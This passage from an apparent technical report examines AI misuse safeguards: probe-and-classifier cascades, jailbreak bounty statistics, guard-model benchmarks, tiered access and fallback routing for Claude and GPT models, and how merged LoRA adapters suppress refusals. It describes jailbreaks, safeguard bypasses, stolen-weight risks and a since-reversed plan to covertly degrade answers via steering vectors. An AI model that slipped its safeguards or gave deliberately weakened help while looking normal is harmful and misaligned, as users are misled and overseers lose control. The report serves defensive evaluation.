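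Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but a streaming probe has to produce a score at every token. Suppose a harmful exchange and a harmless one begin with the same innocent text. If every token counted equally, training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% for that opening, since half the examples containing it are harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead give more weight to the tokens with the highest scores:

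L = Σₜ wₜ · ℓ(y, σ(z̄ₜ))

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

Here y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and ℓ is cross-entropy, which grows as the predicted probability moves away from the label. The temperature τ, set to 1 in the paper, controls how strongly the highest scores dominate.

Suppose a harmful exchange has smoothed logits of −4, −4 and 3 at three positions, and the probe has correctly rated the opening harmless and the ending harmful. An equal average of the three losses would be 2.70, and training would push the first two scores up. With the weights, the last position counts for 99.8% of the total and the loss is only 0.06. If the exchange were harmless, the high score at the end would be a false alarm, and the weighted loss would be 3.04, compared with 1.03 for an equal average. The weighted loss therefore penalizes the probe little for low scores before the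 harm appears, but heavily for a confident false alarm.

On about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier jailbreak attempts, the best probe let through about 1.4% of attacks. That almost matched a guard classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which is a good reason not to let it refuse requests on its own.

### The two-stage cascade

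Anthropic's production system runs the probe on every exchange. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system escalates the exchange to an external classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, then combines their logits:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Suppose the probe gives an exchange a logit of 2. If the classifier gives it −3, the final logit is −0.25, or a probability of 44%. If the classifier gives it 1, the final logit is 1.55, or 82%. With an illustrative refusal threshold of 50%, the system would refuse only in the second case.

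Combining the scores helps because the probe and the external classifier tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's and classifier's scores on jailbreak attempts were less closely correlated than the scores of two external classifiers. They chose the best weights for each pair on the same data they used to report results, which overstates the benefit of combining scores. The overstatement is probably small, because equal weights did nearly as well.

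The cascade saves money because most exchanges never reach the expensive classifier. An attack that the probe scores below its threshold also skips that classifier and gets past the whole system, so the threshold has to be low enough to escalate many harmless exchanges. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system's refusal rate was 0.05%.

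### Comparing four versions

Anthropic paid people to attack four versions of the system. The attackers had eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and could earn up to $35,000. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that drew answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer. The table shows 95% Poisson intervals calculated from the counts.

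| System | Vulnerabilities / attempts | Rate per thousand attempts | 95% interval | Compute (original pair = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 13 / 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.0100–0.0320 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 / 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.0011–0.0320 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | 5 / 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.0029–0.0205 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
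| Cascade with probe (production) | 1 / 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.0001–0.0281 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The production system has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on one vulnerability found in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. A single observed event is compatible with an expected count from 0.025 to 5.57. Dividing these bounds by 198,000 attempts gives the interval in the table, which contains the measured rates of all three other systems.

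We can't conclude from these counts that the production system is harder to break than the original pair. If the two were equally vulnerable, chance would split their 14 vulnerabilities at least this favourably to the production system about 15% of the time. The evidence that judging prompt and reply together helps is somewhat stronger. The three systems that do so had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, against 13 in 695,000 for the original pair. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 4.5% of the time.

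Even these calculations are generous, because they treat every attempt as independent, when one person may send hundreds of variations on a single idea. Anthropic also changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions between rounds, and the classifiers protected three different Claude models across the tests. The savings in computation are much more certain. The production system needs about a fortieth of the computation of the single-exchange classifier, and Anthropic estimates that applying it to Claude Opus 4 traffic would add roughly 1% to the computation.

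A universal jailbreak here means one that draws sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. Participants in the bounty programme found none for the production system or for the earlier cascade of two external classifiers. But experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bounty result is therefore weak evidence that the production system has no universal jailbreak.

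The fall in refusals is also smaller when measured against Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the original design. That version refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the production system's rate of 0.05% is a drop of about a third. Anthropic's figure of 87% comes from comparing 0.05% with the 0.38% refused by its original system. The production system refuses slightly more than either of the two intermediate designs.

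### Why most refusals can be mistaken

At the measured rates, the production system would escalate 55,000 of every one million exchanges and refuse 500. Anthropic does not report how many exchanges were harmful. For illustration, if ten were harmful and the system refused all ten, the other 490 refusals, or 98%, would be mistakes.

The general formula is:

share of refusals that are correct = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

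Here π is the share of exchanges that are harmful, r is the share of harmful exchanges the system refuses, and f is the share of harmless exchanges it refuses. In the example, π is 0.00001, r is 1 and f is about 0.00049, so 2% of refusals are correct. With 100 harmful exchanges and the same 500 refusals, 80% of refusals would be mistakes.

A system can be worth running even if most of its refusals are mistaken. In the example, more than 99.95% of harmless exchanges go through, and all ten harmful ones are blocked. But a flag is poor evidence against the person who sent the request, which matters when an operator decides whether to block a reply, switch to another model or investigate an account.

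This is also why the escalation step is useful. Only ten of the 55,000 escalated exchanges are harmful. If the probe refused exchanges directly at the same threshold, it would refuse 54,990 harmless ones instead of 490.

### Probes for detecting cyber misuse

Google DeepMind uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that probes can do well on short prompts and fail on long ones. A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 13.7% of short attacks but 99.1% of attacks buried in very large amounts of code, because averaging diluted the scores of a few suspicious tokens with those of hundreds of thousands of harmless ones.

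Their preferred probe averages scores within each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. It missed 3.0% of the long attacks, although they had trained it only on short prompts. Training another type of probe on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade, but with a different rule from Anthropic's. It passes requests with clearly low probe scores, flags those with clearly high scores, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade sent about 8% of requests to Gemini and made fewer errors than either the probe or Gemini alone, though the error bars were wide. When another model rewrote attacks to conceal them, the preferred probe missed 42.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a guard classifier, missed 20.7%. The study covered only prompts, not replies.

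Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a probe for Reflection AI's model Beam. The probe updates a small internal state at every token, so its score can depend on earlier parts of a conversation. They divided each training conversation into chunks, such as a request or an action, and labelled each one separately. This trains the probe to distinguish a harmful request from the harmless refusal that follows it.

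The probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3 used as a guard classifier. Each threshold was set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set. The comparison favours the probe in two ways. First, another language model produced the test labels, and the probe was trained on labels made by the same process. Second, the test left out chunks that this process could not label consistently, which probably removed many of the hardest cases.

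A 5% false-positive setting would be far too high for ordinary traffic, but the validation conversations were unusually difficult. At the same setting, the probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another source. Kimi K3, which judged whole sessions instead of monitoring each token, flagged 0.03%. At these rates, a million such sessions would produce about 5,600 false alarms from the probe and 300 from Kimi K3.

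Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had already succeeded against Beam. The share of all attempts that succeeded and escaped detection fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But at least one successful attack still went undetected for 16 of the 88 types of harmful behaviour tested. The attackers had received no feedback from the probe, so the test doesn't show how well the probe would detect attacks designed to evade it.

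### Downloadable guard models and cloud filters

Operators who can't build their own classifiers can download a guard model or use a cloud filter. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems, including specialised guards and general models prompted to act as guards. None of the researchers works for a company that sells guards. The results include these figures, in per cent.

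| Task | System | Harmful items caught | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Qwen3Guard 8B (downloadable guard) | 94.9 | 0.0 |
| Harmful requests | gpt-oss-120b (general open-weight model) | 93.5 | 0.3 |
| Harmful replies | Qwen3Guard 8B | 95.8 | 0.0 |
| Harmful replies | GPT-5.2 (general hosted model) | 95.4 | 0.0 |
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard (cloud filter) | 95.3 | 81.9 |
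| Jailbreaks | GPT-5.2 | 90.5 | 15.9 |

A specialised guard works as well as a general model on plainly worded requests and replies, and is usually faster. Qwen3Guard took 0.19 seconds per request, compared with 0.72 for gpt-oss-120b. However, many specialised guards seem to react to the form of a jailbreak rather than its content, so they also flag harmless requests written in the same style. The median false positive rate on such requests was 50.4% for specialised guards and 14.2% for general models.

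The zeros in the table need the same caution as the perfect scores of the adapter scans. The test of harmful requests included only 300 harmless prompts, none of them borderline, so a guard could flag none and still have an actual false positive rate of about 1%. At that rate, a million harmless exchanges would produce 10,000 mistaken flags, about 20 times as many as in the Anthropic example.

Good results on public tests may not carry over to new prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten downloadable guard models on published prompts and on 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard 8B was the most accurate overall, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the published prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B fell by only 6.5 percentage points.

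Young suspects that some guards were trained on the published prompts. That may be right, but many of the new prompts also presented harmful requests as business or research, which would make them harder for any guard. Only ten of the 145 were harmless, so the result provides little evidence about false alarms. Two of the guards also sometimes answered a harmful prompt instead of classifying it. Software that needs a "safe" or "unsafe" verdict has to treat such output as a failure.

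The same guard can look strong or weak depending on the test. Young found that versions of Llama Guard caught between 4.5% and 21.8% of harmful prompts, but in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), Llama Guard 3 1B blocked more than 98% of harmful medical questions. Young counted every prompt from two jailbreak collections as one to refuse, whereas Waibl and colleagues count a harmless request as harmless even when it is worded like a jailbreak. Operators therefore need to check how a test defines harm before they rely on its figures.

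The medical test also shows how much false positives vary between guards with similar detection rates. Llama Guard 3 1B blocked 6.4% of harmless clinical questions, and Google's ShieldGemma 2B blocked 1.3%. For a service that receives 10,000 such questions a day, the difference would be about 510 wrongly blocked questions.

Cloud filters are easier to set up because the provider runs the classifier. By default, Azure blocks prompts and replies that reach medium severity in any of the four categories it uses to check training data, and also checks prompts for jailbreaks. Customers can configure these filters, but the filters also lack a category for fraud or hacking, so a customer worried about either needs another control.

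### Languages other than English

Tasawong and colleagues compared guards on the same general prompts in English and in human-checked translations into seven Southeast Asian languages. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how well a guard's scores separate harmful prompts from safe ones across all thresholds. A perfect guard would score 100.

| System | English | Southeast Asian languages |
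|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1 | 90.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 93.9 | 90.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 92.6 | 84.6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 88.0 | 78.3 |
| Lakera Guard | 82.4 | 72.6 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 80.0 | 74.5 |
| Google Model Armor | 79.1 | 72.5 |

All seven did worse outside English, and the newer Llama Guard 4 lost more than its predecessor. The four cloud filters at the bottom scored lower in English too. Some of that gap may come from the scoring, because several cloud filters return only a few severity levels, so their prompts are harder to rank precisely. Microsoft says it trained and tested Azure's text filters in English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese, which include none of the seven Southeast Asian languages.

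A guard model that can process Thai may still miss content that is offensive in Thailand. Tasawong and colleagues also tested requests for content that breaks local taboos, and average scores fell by about 36 points even when the requests were in English. This measure tends to fall when a test contains a smaller share of harmful prompts, so the drop probably overstates how much worse the guards do on this content.

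A guard trained in several languages can perform as well in another language as it does in English. *FanarGuard* (2025) reports that PolyGuard-Ministral, which was trained on 17 languages, had an average F1 score of 0.79 in English and 0.83 in Arabic over five public tests. F1 combines the share of harmful items a guard catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

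Local law may also prohibit things that no guard's standard categories include. In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a test from regulations and official guidance in 13 language settings. On the simplest harmful requests, Llama Guard 3 8B caught 34% and Qwen3Guard 8B caught 44%. Unlike those two, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20B received the relevant rule with each request. It caught 94%, but also flagged 27% of harmless requests.

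Zhao and colleagues' own guard, BabelGuard-7B, did best, catching 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flagging 6% of harmless ones. They had trained it on data built in the same way as the test, so an outside evaluation would be more convincing. Llama Guard 3 1B did no better than chance, flagging 46% of both harmful and harmless requests. The same guard had blocked more than 98% of harmful questions in the medical test.

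### What a self-hosted deployment has to supply

The company with the database assistant from the first section runs Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on its own server, so it doesn't get a hosted provider's filters and has to add any it wants. It can't simply buy Anthropic's system. Waibl and colleagues note that providers typically use such classifiers around their own models and don't offer them separately.

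A downloadable guard is the easiest place to start. The company has to run it, connect it to the serving engine, and decide whether to check prompts, replies or both. If the company checks replies, it also has to hold back each batch of tokens until the guard approves it. Otherwise the user may read part of a harmful answer before the guard stops it. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering adds another text to check, so *TRACE* (2026) scores guards separately on the prompt, the reasoning and the final reply.

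A probe takes less compute to run but is harder to obtain. Like the side network in the previous section, it has to match the model and any adapter loaded onto it, so the company would need its own labelled examples. Alfano and colleagues used more than a million labelled chunks, and detection was still improving at that size, though a narrower probe might need fewer.

Software for running a probe is easier to find. Alfano and colleagues provide integrations for vLLM and SGLang, another serving engine. With 64 simultaneous users, their probe reduced output by 4.8% when it shared a graphics processor with the model, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Running the probe on its own processor reduced output by only 0.6%, but required a fifth processor in addition to the four that ran the model.

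*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents an open-source library that runs probes in vLLM either inline or asynchronously. An inline probe can stop a request before the next token, but generation has to wait for the probe. An asynchronous probe adds no delay to the reply, so it is better suited to logging and later review than to blocking.

The company also has to decide what happens when a guard or probe crashes or takes too long. A system that "fails open" lets the exchange continue without the check, and one that "fails closed" stops it. Khatri's library supports both for inline probes. Failing open may be reasonable for a tool that writes sales queries, but a service that handles dangerous biology should probably fail closed. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could create effective jailbreaks, so the company should test the whole path from request to reply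 as well as the classifier.

The guard's default threshold may also be wrong for the company's traffic. Tasawong and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 8B and ShieldGemma 9B had their best F1 scores at thresholds near 0.1, well below the usual 0.5. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful content but raises more false alarms, and the company can only find out how many by testing the guard on its own requests.

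Such a test would need about 6,000 harmless exchanges, with no false alarms, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.05% of harmless exchanges would be blocked. Real traffic will contain too few harmful requests to measure detection, so someone also has to write harmful requests in every language the staff use.

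## Access tiers and fallback when one model serves several endpoints

A provider that hosts its own model can run different classifiers at different endpoints. It can then block hacking requests from the public and allow them from security teams it has vetted, while using the same weights for both groups. Users who share one set of controls belong to the same access tier.

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released a pair of models of this kind, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of one model with the same weights. Fable 5 has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and Mythos 5 runs without some of them.

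### One set of weights, several configurations

Like Anthropic's other recent leading models, Fable 5 has classifiers that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It also has new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry in general, the development of leading AI models, and distillation (training a competing model on another model's answers). When one of these new classifiers flags a request in Anthropic's apps, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic set the classifiers cautiously so that it could release Fable 5 sooner, and at launch the model fell back to Opus 4.8 for most requests about biology and chemistry.

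The name "Mythos 5" covers more than one set of controls. The first users were members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend critical software, and they got the model with its cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned a programme for biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic's guide for developers, states more simply that Mythos 5 does not include the classifiers. A control map needs a row for each programme, because an auditor can't tell from the model's name which classifiers are running.

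Anthropic kept the arrangement in later versions. The *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, released on September 1, describes a Life Sciences Verification Program that gives vetted users Mythos 5.1 with looser biology safeguards, and a cyber equivalent promised for the near future. By the release of version 5.2 on November 9, organisations could apply through both programmes, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

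All Claude Enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.1 indirectly through Claude Security, which scans their code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches for a person to review. Because the product limits the model to one defensive task, Anthropic doesn't have to vet each customer as closely as it would for open-ended use.

Version 5.1 also moved searching source code for vulnerabilities into the general tier, so anyone can use Fable 5.1 for it. Fable 5.1 still blocks the same search in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which companies usually ship software. Anthropic reasons that defenders tend to have the source code and that attackers more often work from binaries. The distinction is useful but rough, because attackers can read open-source code as easily as its maintainers can, and a company checking a supplier's product may have only the binary.

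### What happens when a classifier fires

The next step depends on which app or programming interface carried the request. For the Messages API, which developers' software uses to reach Claude, the default is to block.

| Surface | What happens to a flagged request | What the user or developer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps | An Opus model answers | A notice that names the model |
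| Some other Claude interfaces | An Opus model answers, and the customer can't change this | An event in the session record |
| Messages API, default setting | The classifier blocks it | A refusal with its category |
| Messages API with server-side fallback | Another Claude model answers, if the category has a fallback | A reply that names the model and marks the handover |
| Message Batches (bulk jobs) | The classifier blocks it; server-side fallback is unavailable | A result marked "succeeded" that contains a refusal |

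Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five categories of refusal: cyber harm, biological harm, the development of competing AI models, attempts to make the model write out its internal reasoning, and other harms. A developer who turns on server-side fallback can either let Anthropic choose the second model or specify up to three models to try in order. Anthropic recommends no fallback for some categories, including requests for internal reasoning, so those requests remain refused under its default routing.

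A classifier can also fire partway through a reply. If the API is streaming the reply, the developer keeps the text already sent and the second model continues from it, so Fable may write the start of an answer and Opus the rest. Without streaming, the API drops the partial text and the second model answers from the beginning.

Once a conversation has fallen back, the API usually sends later requests in it straight to the fallback model for about an hour, if those requests also have fallback turned on. This avoids paying for repeated refusals, but a harmless follow-up question may also go to the weaker model.

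Other companies' cloud services add more variation. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a guide to using the model on Amazon Bedrock, advises customers to plan for refusals as a normal response because the model refuses materially more often than earlier Claude models. Developers on Bedrock can still write software that retries a refused request on another model.

These differences make refusals harder to measure. A tester who sends the same harmful requests to the app and the API could record answers from Opus in one and refusals in the other, even though the same classifier flagged the requests in both. Inspect, testing software from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), records which model produced each reply. But according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, it ignores its fallback setting on Bedrock and two other cloud platforms, and in batch jobs. Testers also have to separate the classifiers' decisions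 from the model's own. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* explains that the API reports both as refusals, and that the category identifies the classifier responsible.

In all these cases, the block is the safety control, and fallback makes it less disruptive for users. If a developer forgets to turn fallback on, some requests go unanswered, but the protection stays the same.

### How much the fallback model withholds

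Fallback makes a broad classifier more tolerable, because a false alarm leaves the user with a weaker answer instead of none. A simple estimate of the loss is:

loss = f · (1 − q)

Here f is the share of harmless requests that the classifier flags, and q is the usefulness of the second model's answer as a fraction of the first's. If f is 5% and q is 0.8, the loss is 1%, the same as refusing 1% of harmless requests.

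Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. In the Sonnet 4.5 trial described in the previous section, the safeguards stopped 0.05% of exchanges with a refusal. The two rates aren't directly comparable because a session can contain many exchanges, but Anthropic accepted far more interruptions with Fable 5.

Anthropic has since narrowed some of the classifiers. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August. The classifiers still block work in areas such as virology and toxicology, which could serve medicine or weapons.

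The loss to public users is easier to measure in cybersecurity. ExploitBench awards up to 16 points for progress towards a working attack, and Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.8. CyberScoop's *Anthropic’s new model is Mythos on a leash* reports that Opus 4.8 averaged about 5 out of 16 on a similar test. In tests on the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. All of these models were tested without their safeguards.

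A hacking request that falls back from Fable to Opus 4.8 meets a second set of controls, because Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards. Given a general description, Opus 4.8 could reproduce nearly 80% of known vulnerabilities in real open-source projects without those safeguards and 1% with them, according to CyberScoop.

In the 5.1 card, Anthropic reports that the classifiers fired consistently across its cyber tests, so Fable 5.1 performed almost identically to Opus 4.8 on them. That is good evidence about people who don't try to hide what they want. But anyone who gets past the classifiers reaches the full model, so the jailbreak tests matter more for determined attackers. Before Fable 5's release, Anthropic ran an outside bounty programme that found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

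The fallback model can also change. At launch, server-side fallback went only to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* now also permits Opus 5 as a target for Fable 5 and 5.1. A developer who switches to Opus 5 sends flagged requests to a model with different safeguards, so a control map should record the versions of both the primary and fallback models.

### The hidden safeguard against AI development

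Anthropic's first safeguards against requests about frontier AI development would "not be visible to the user", according to the original *System Card*. Fable 5 would answer a flagged request itself, but with deliberately limited help. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the card by Mowshowitz, quotes the planned methods, which included rewriting the prompt and using steering vectors. A steering vector changes the model's activations as it generates a reply:

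h′ = h + αv

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, v is a fixed direction and α is the strength of the change. With a suitable v, the model could write worse code while its reply still looked like an ordinary attempt. Anthropic also listed lightweight fine-tuning, which includes LoRA, so an adapter could have served as the hidden control.

Anthropic worried that Fable 5 could speed up other developers who were building equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. The company's terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but they would not stop the people most willing to break them. Classifiers targeted narrow work such as building pretraining pipelines, distributed training systems and specialised chips.

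A hidden control has a practical advantage over a visible block. An attacker who sees a block learns that a particular wording failed and can keep rewording the request until one gets through, so the provider has to block a wider range of requests, including more harmless ones. A hidden control gives attackers less feedback, so it can stay narrow. Mowshowitz makes this argument in the review but still considers hiding the control a serious mistake.

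The main objection is that users can't tell whether the control has affected them. If an engineer asks Fable 5 for help with a training system and gets slow, faulty code, the model may have made a mistake, or Anthropic may have weakened it on purpose. Mowshowitz points out that many people whose requests never triggered the safeguard would still suspect that they had. On this view, a visible fallback would do less damage even if it were triggered ten times as often, because users would know about it and would still get answers from Opus 4.8.

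Researchers have another reason to object, because a test of Fable 5's programming ability could include tasks that triggered the safeguard, and the resulting low scores would look like a limit of the model. Nobody outside Anthropic could have told whether the safeguard or the model caused a low score, or measured how often the safeguard was triggered by mistake.

Deliberately weakened help can lead a user to rely on bad work, whereas an ordinary refusal at least lets them look for help elsewhere. This difference matters even though, as a defender of hidden controls can point out, all developers train their models in ways that limit some answers without notice.

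Anthropic reversed the decision after a strong public reaction. On June 11, two days after launch, it replaced the hidden safeguard with one that triggers a visible fallback to an Opus model and revised the card. Developers using the API now see a separate category for these refusals.

The visible version still has the weakness that the hidden one was meant to avoid, though Anthropic's billing rules may partly make up for it. The API charges for a refusal in this category even if the model has produced no output, as it does for biology and internal reasoning. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards and applies to categories with few false positives. The API doesn't charge for cyber refusals that arrive before any output.

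Anthropic has also changed the emphasis in its description of the category. In the card, it justifies the safeguard by the risks of faster AI development. In its developer documentation, it describes the category as help with competing AI models, which its commercial terms restrict. Both reasons can be sincere, but secrecy was harder to defend because the safeguard protects Anthropic's business as well as the public.

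### Default Astra and Daybreak Blue

OpenAI also limits the cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra by account. Most users get the default configuration. On September 1, OpenAI said it was reserving advanced security work for a small group of testers and would then expand access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Accounts it considers higher risk get less help than the default because OpenAI applies the stricter trained boundary described earlier and monitors them over a wider context.

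Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench came from a version with Daybreak Blue access. OpenAI then tested that version on 20 newer, high-severity vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. During the test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. The announcement gives no matching scores for the default configuration, so the results don't show how much of this capability ordinary users lose.

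OpenAI says Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, but does not explain in its announcement who qualifies, what evidence applicants must provide or how it checks accounts after admitting them. Without those details, outsiders can't judge how hard it would be for an attacker to get access.

The two companies also create their access tiers differently. Anthropic keeps the weights identical and mainly changes the classifiers around them. OpenAI uses classifiers too, but part of the difference between its tiers comes from Astra's training. OpenAI's announcement describes checks that slow, pause or stop work, but doesn't mention sending flagged requests to a weaker model.

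OpenAI runs a separate monitor for actions by Astra that may be unauthorised, even when the user has asked for nothing harmful. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may get a chance to review the action and continue, but in the API the task stops. An automated job can therefore fail where someone using the app could have approved the next step.

### Identity checks, endpoint settings and stolen weights

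Access tiers are useful because defenders often need the same capabilities that attackers want. A vetted tier could have given the team that investigated the Hugging Face break-in access to a stronger hosted model without opening that model to everyone.

A provider can only separate users by facts it can check. On June 12, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it suspended both models for all users because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to establish users' nationality.

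The government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. It nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 returned first to a set of government-approved US organisations.

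Vetting an organisation also doesn't establish who is using its account. A thief with a partner's access key, or a dishonest employee, could send requests that the public endpoint would block. To help detect such misuse, Anthropic required all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic to be kept for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms. Stored traffic can reveal an attack spread over many requests, but often only after the model has answered some of them.

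Endpoint settings are another weak point. Anthropic can lift a safeguard for a vetted biologist without retraining the model, but a mistaken setting could lift it for the public just as easily. Testing the weights would not reveal the error, because the weights would be correct. The provider has to send test requests through every endpoint, using an account from each tier, and repeat the tests when the settings change.

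Someone who stole the weights would bypass all of these controls, which run on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners manage. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, so the thief would have both models. The only remaining protection would be trained refusals, which fine-tuning can remove.

Anthropic acknowledges in the June card that a highly sophisticated and well-resourced state actor that made a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of accessing Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It did not believe that such actors were prioritising these attempts, or that the risk was higher than for other generally available models, and it was still developing protections against the threat. Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from new chemical or biological weapons as low, but higher than for any of its previous models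 and with significant uncertainty.

Filtering the training data would leave less for a thief to take, but the vetted biologists would then need a separate database or a second model, which would also need protection.

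## Safety when adapters are combined or merged

An operator may want one model to have several skills, such as writing database queries and explaining them in the company's tone of voice. If an adapter already exists for each skill, combining them takes much less compute than training a new adapter for all of them. But safety tests of the separate adapters don't show how the combination will behave.

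### A weighted sum of updates

To merge n adapters, the operator adds their corrections to each base matrix:

W = W0 + λ₁ΔW₁ + λ₂ΔW₂ + … + λₙΔWₙ

Each ΔW is one adapter's update, and its λ scales that update, so a λ of 1 applies it in full and a λ of 0.5 applies half. *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general formula in which each update can first go through a clean-up step. One clean-up method, TIES, drops the smallest changes and resolves conflicts where adapters change the same weight in opposite directions. Another, DARE, drops changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate.

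Suppose a model refuses a harmful request whenever its refusal margin is above zero, and the margin starts at 0.5. Two adapters each subtract 0.3. With either one loaded alone, the margin is 0.2 and the model still refuses, but with both at full strength, it is −0.1 and the model complies. Each adapter would pass a refusal test on its own, because the test records only whether the model refused, not how much of the margin was left.

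This illustration is simplified, because real models are not linear. Updates to a single matrix add up exactly, but the network applies nonlinear functions between its layers, and one adapter's change to an early layer alters the input that another adapter receives later. The combined effect can be larger or smaller than the sum of the separate effects, so even precise measurements of each adapter would not show how large their combined effect could be. Research in 2026 showed that adapters that look harmless individually can suppress refusals when combined.

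Merging software also has to add each adapter's update as a whole product, BA. A program that added the B matrices and the A matrices separately would compute (B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂), which also contains B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, two terms that nobody trained or tested.

Adapters from public libraries usually change the same parts of a model. In *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, Kliukovkin (2026) examined 7,051 public LoRA adapters for seven base models and found that about three-quarters change all seven main matrices in each layer they adapt. Merging two of them therefore usually applies two sets of changes to the same weights.

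### Refusals lost after merging

As described earlier, Qwen3-4B Instruct's refusals fell from 99% to 9% when Li and colleagues tested it with a malicious adapter. They had merged that adapter with an ordinary one trained on common-sense questions. The model's accuracy on yes-or-no reading questions fell only from 73.4% to roughly 72.4%, so an operator who tested only the new skill would have noticed almost nothing.

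We can learn very little from the same merge on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, because that model rarely refused these prompts even before the merge. Li and colleagues deliberately poisoned one of the two adapters, so the Qwen result shows that a harmful adapter can keep its effect after merging, but not how often harmless adapters do damage by accident.

Ma and colleagues studied operators who merge in good faith. They built 120 merged models from three open-weight models, using four merging methods at five strengths. Each merged model contains one added update, either a maths update or a public update that removes refusals, so the experiment measures the effect of merging a single update, not of combining several.

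Before merging, Qwen2.5 7B complied with 20% of 400 fixed harmful requests and Llama 3.1 8B with 17%. Both complied with fewer after any of the maths merges, but Ma and colleagues attribute most of this apparent improvement to how the grading models judged requests for copyrighted text. Mistral 7B complied with 48% before merging and with more after merging with either update. The maths update raised its compliance about as much as the update meant to remove refusals. The four merging methods gave results within 3.5 points of each other, so the base model and update mattered much more than the method.

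Ma and colleagues then ran an automated attack that adapts its prompts to the model, with 50 of the harmful requests. Compliance by the Qwen maths merges rose from 10–24% to 28–38%, while the Llama maths merges stayed at 12% or below. A different attack, based on published jailbreak wordings, succeeded on 66–76% of requests to Qwen merges that had looked safe and 22–24% of requests to the Llama ones.

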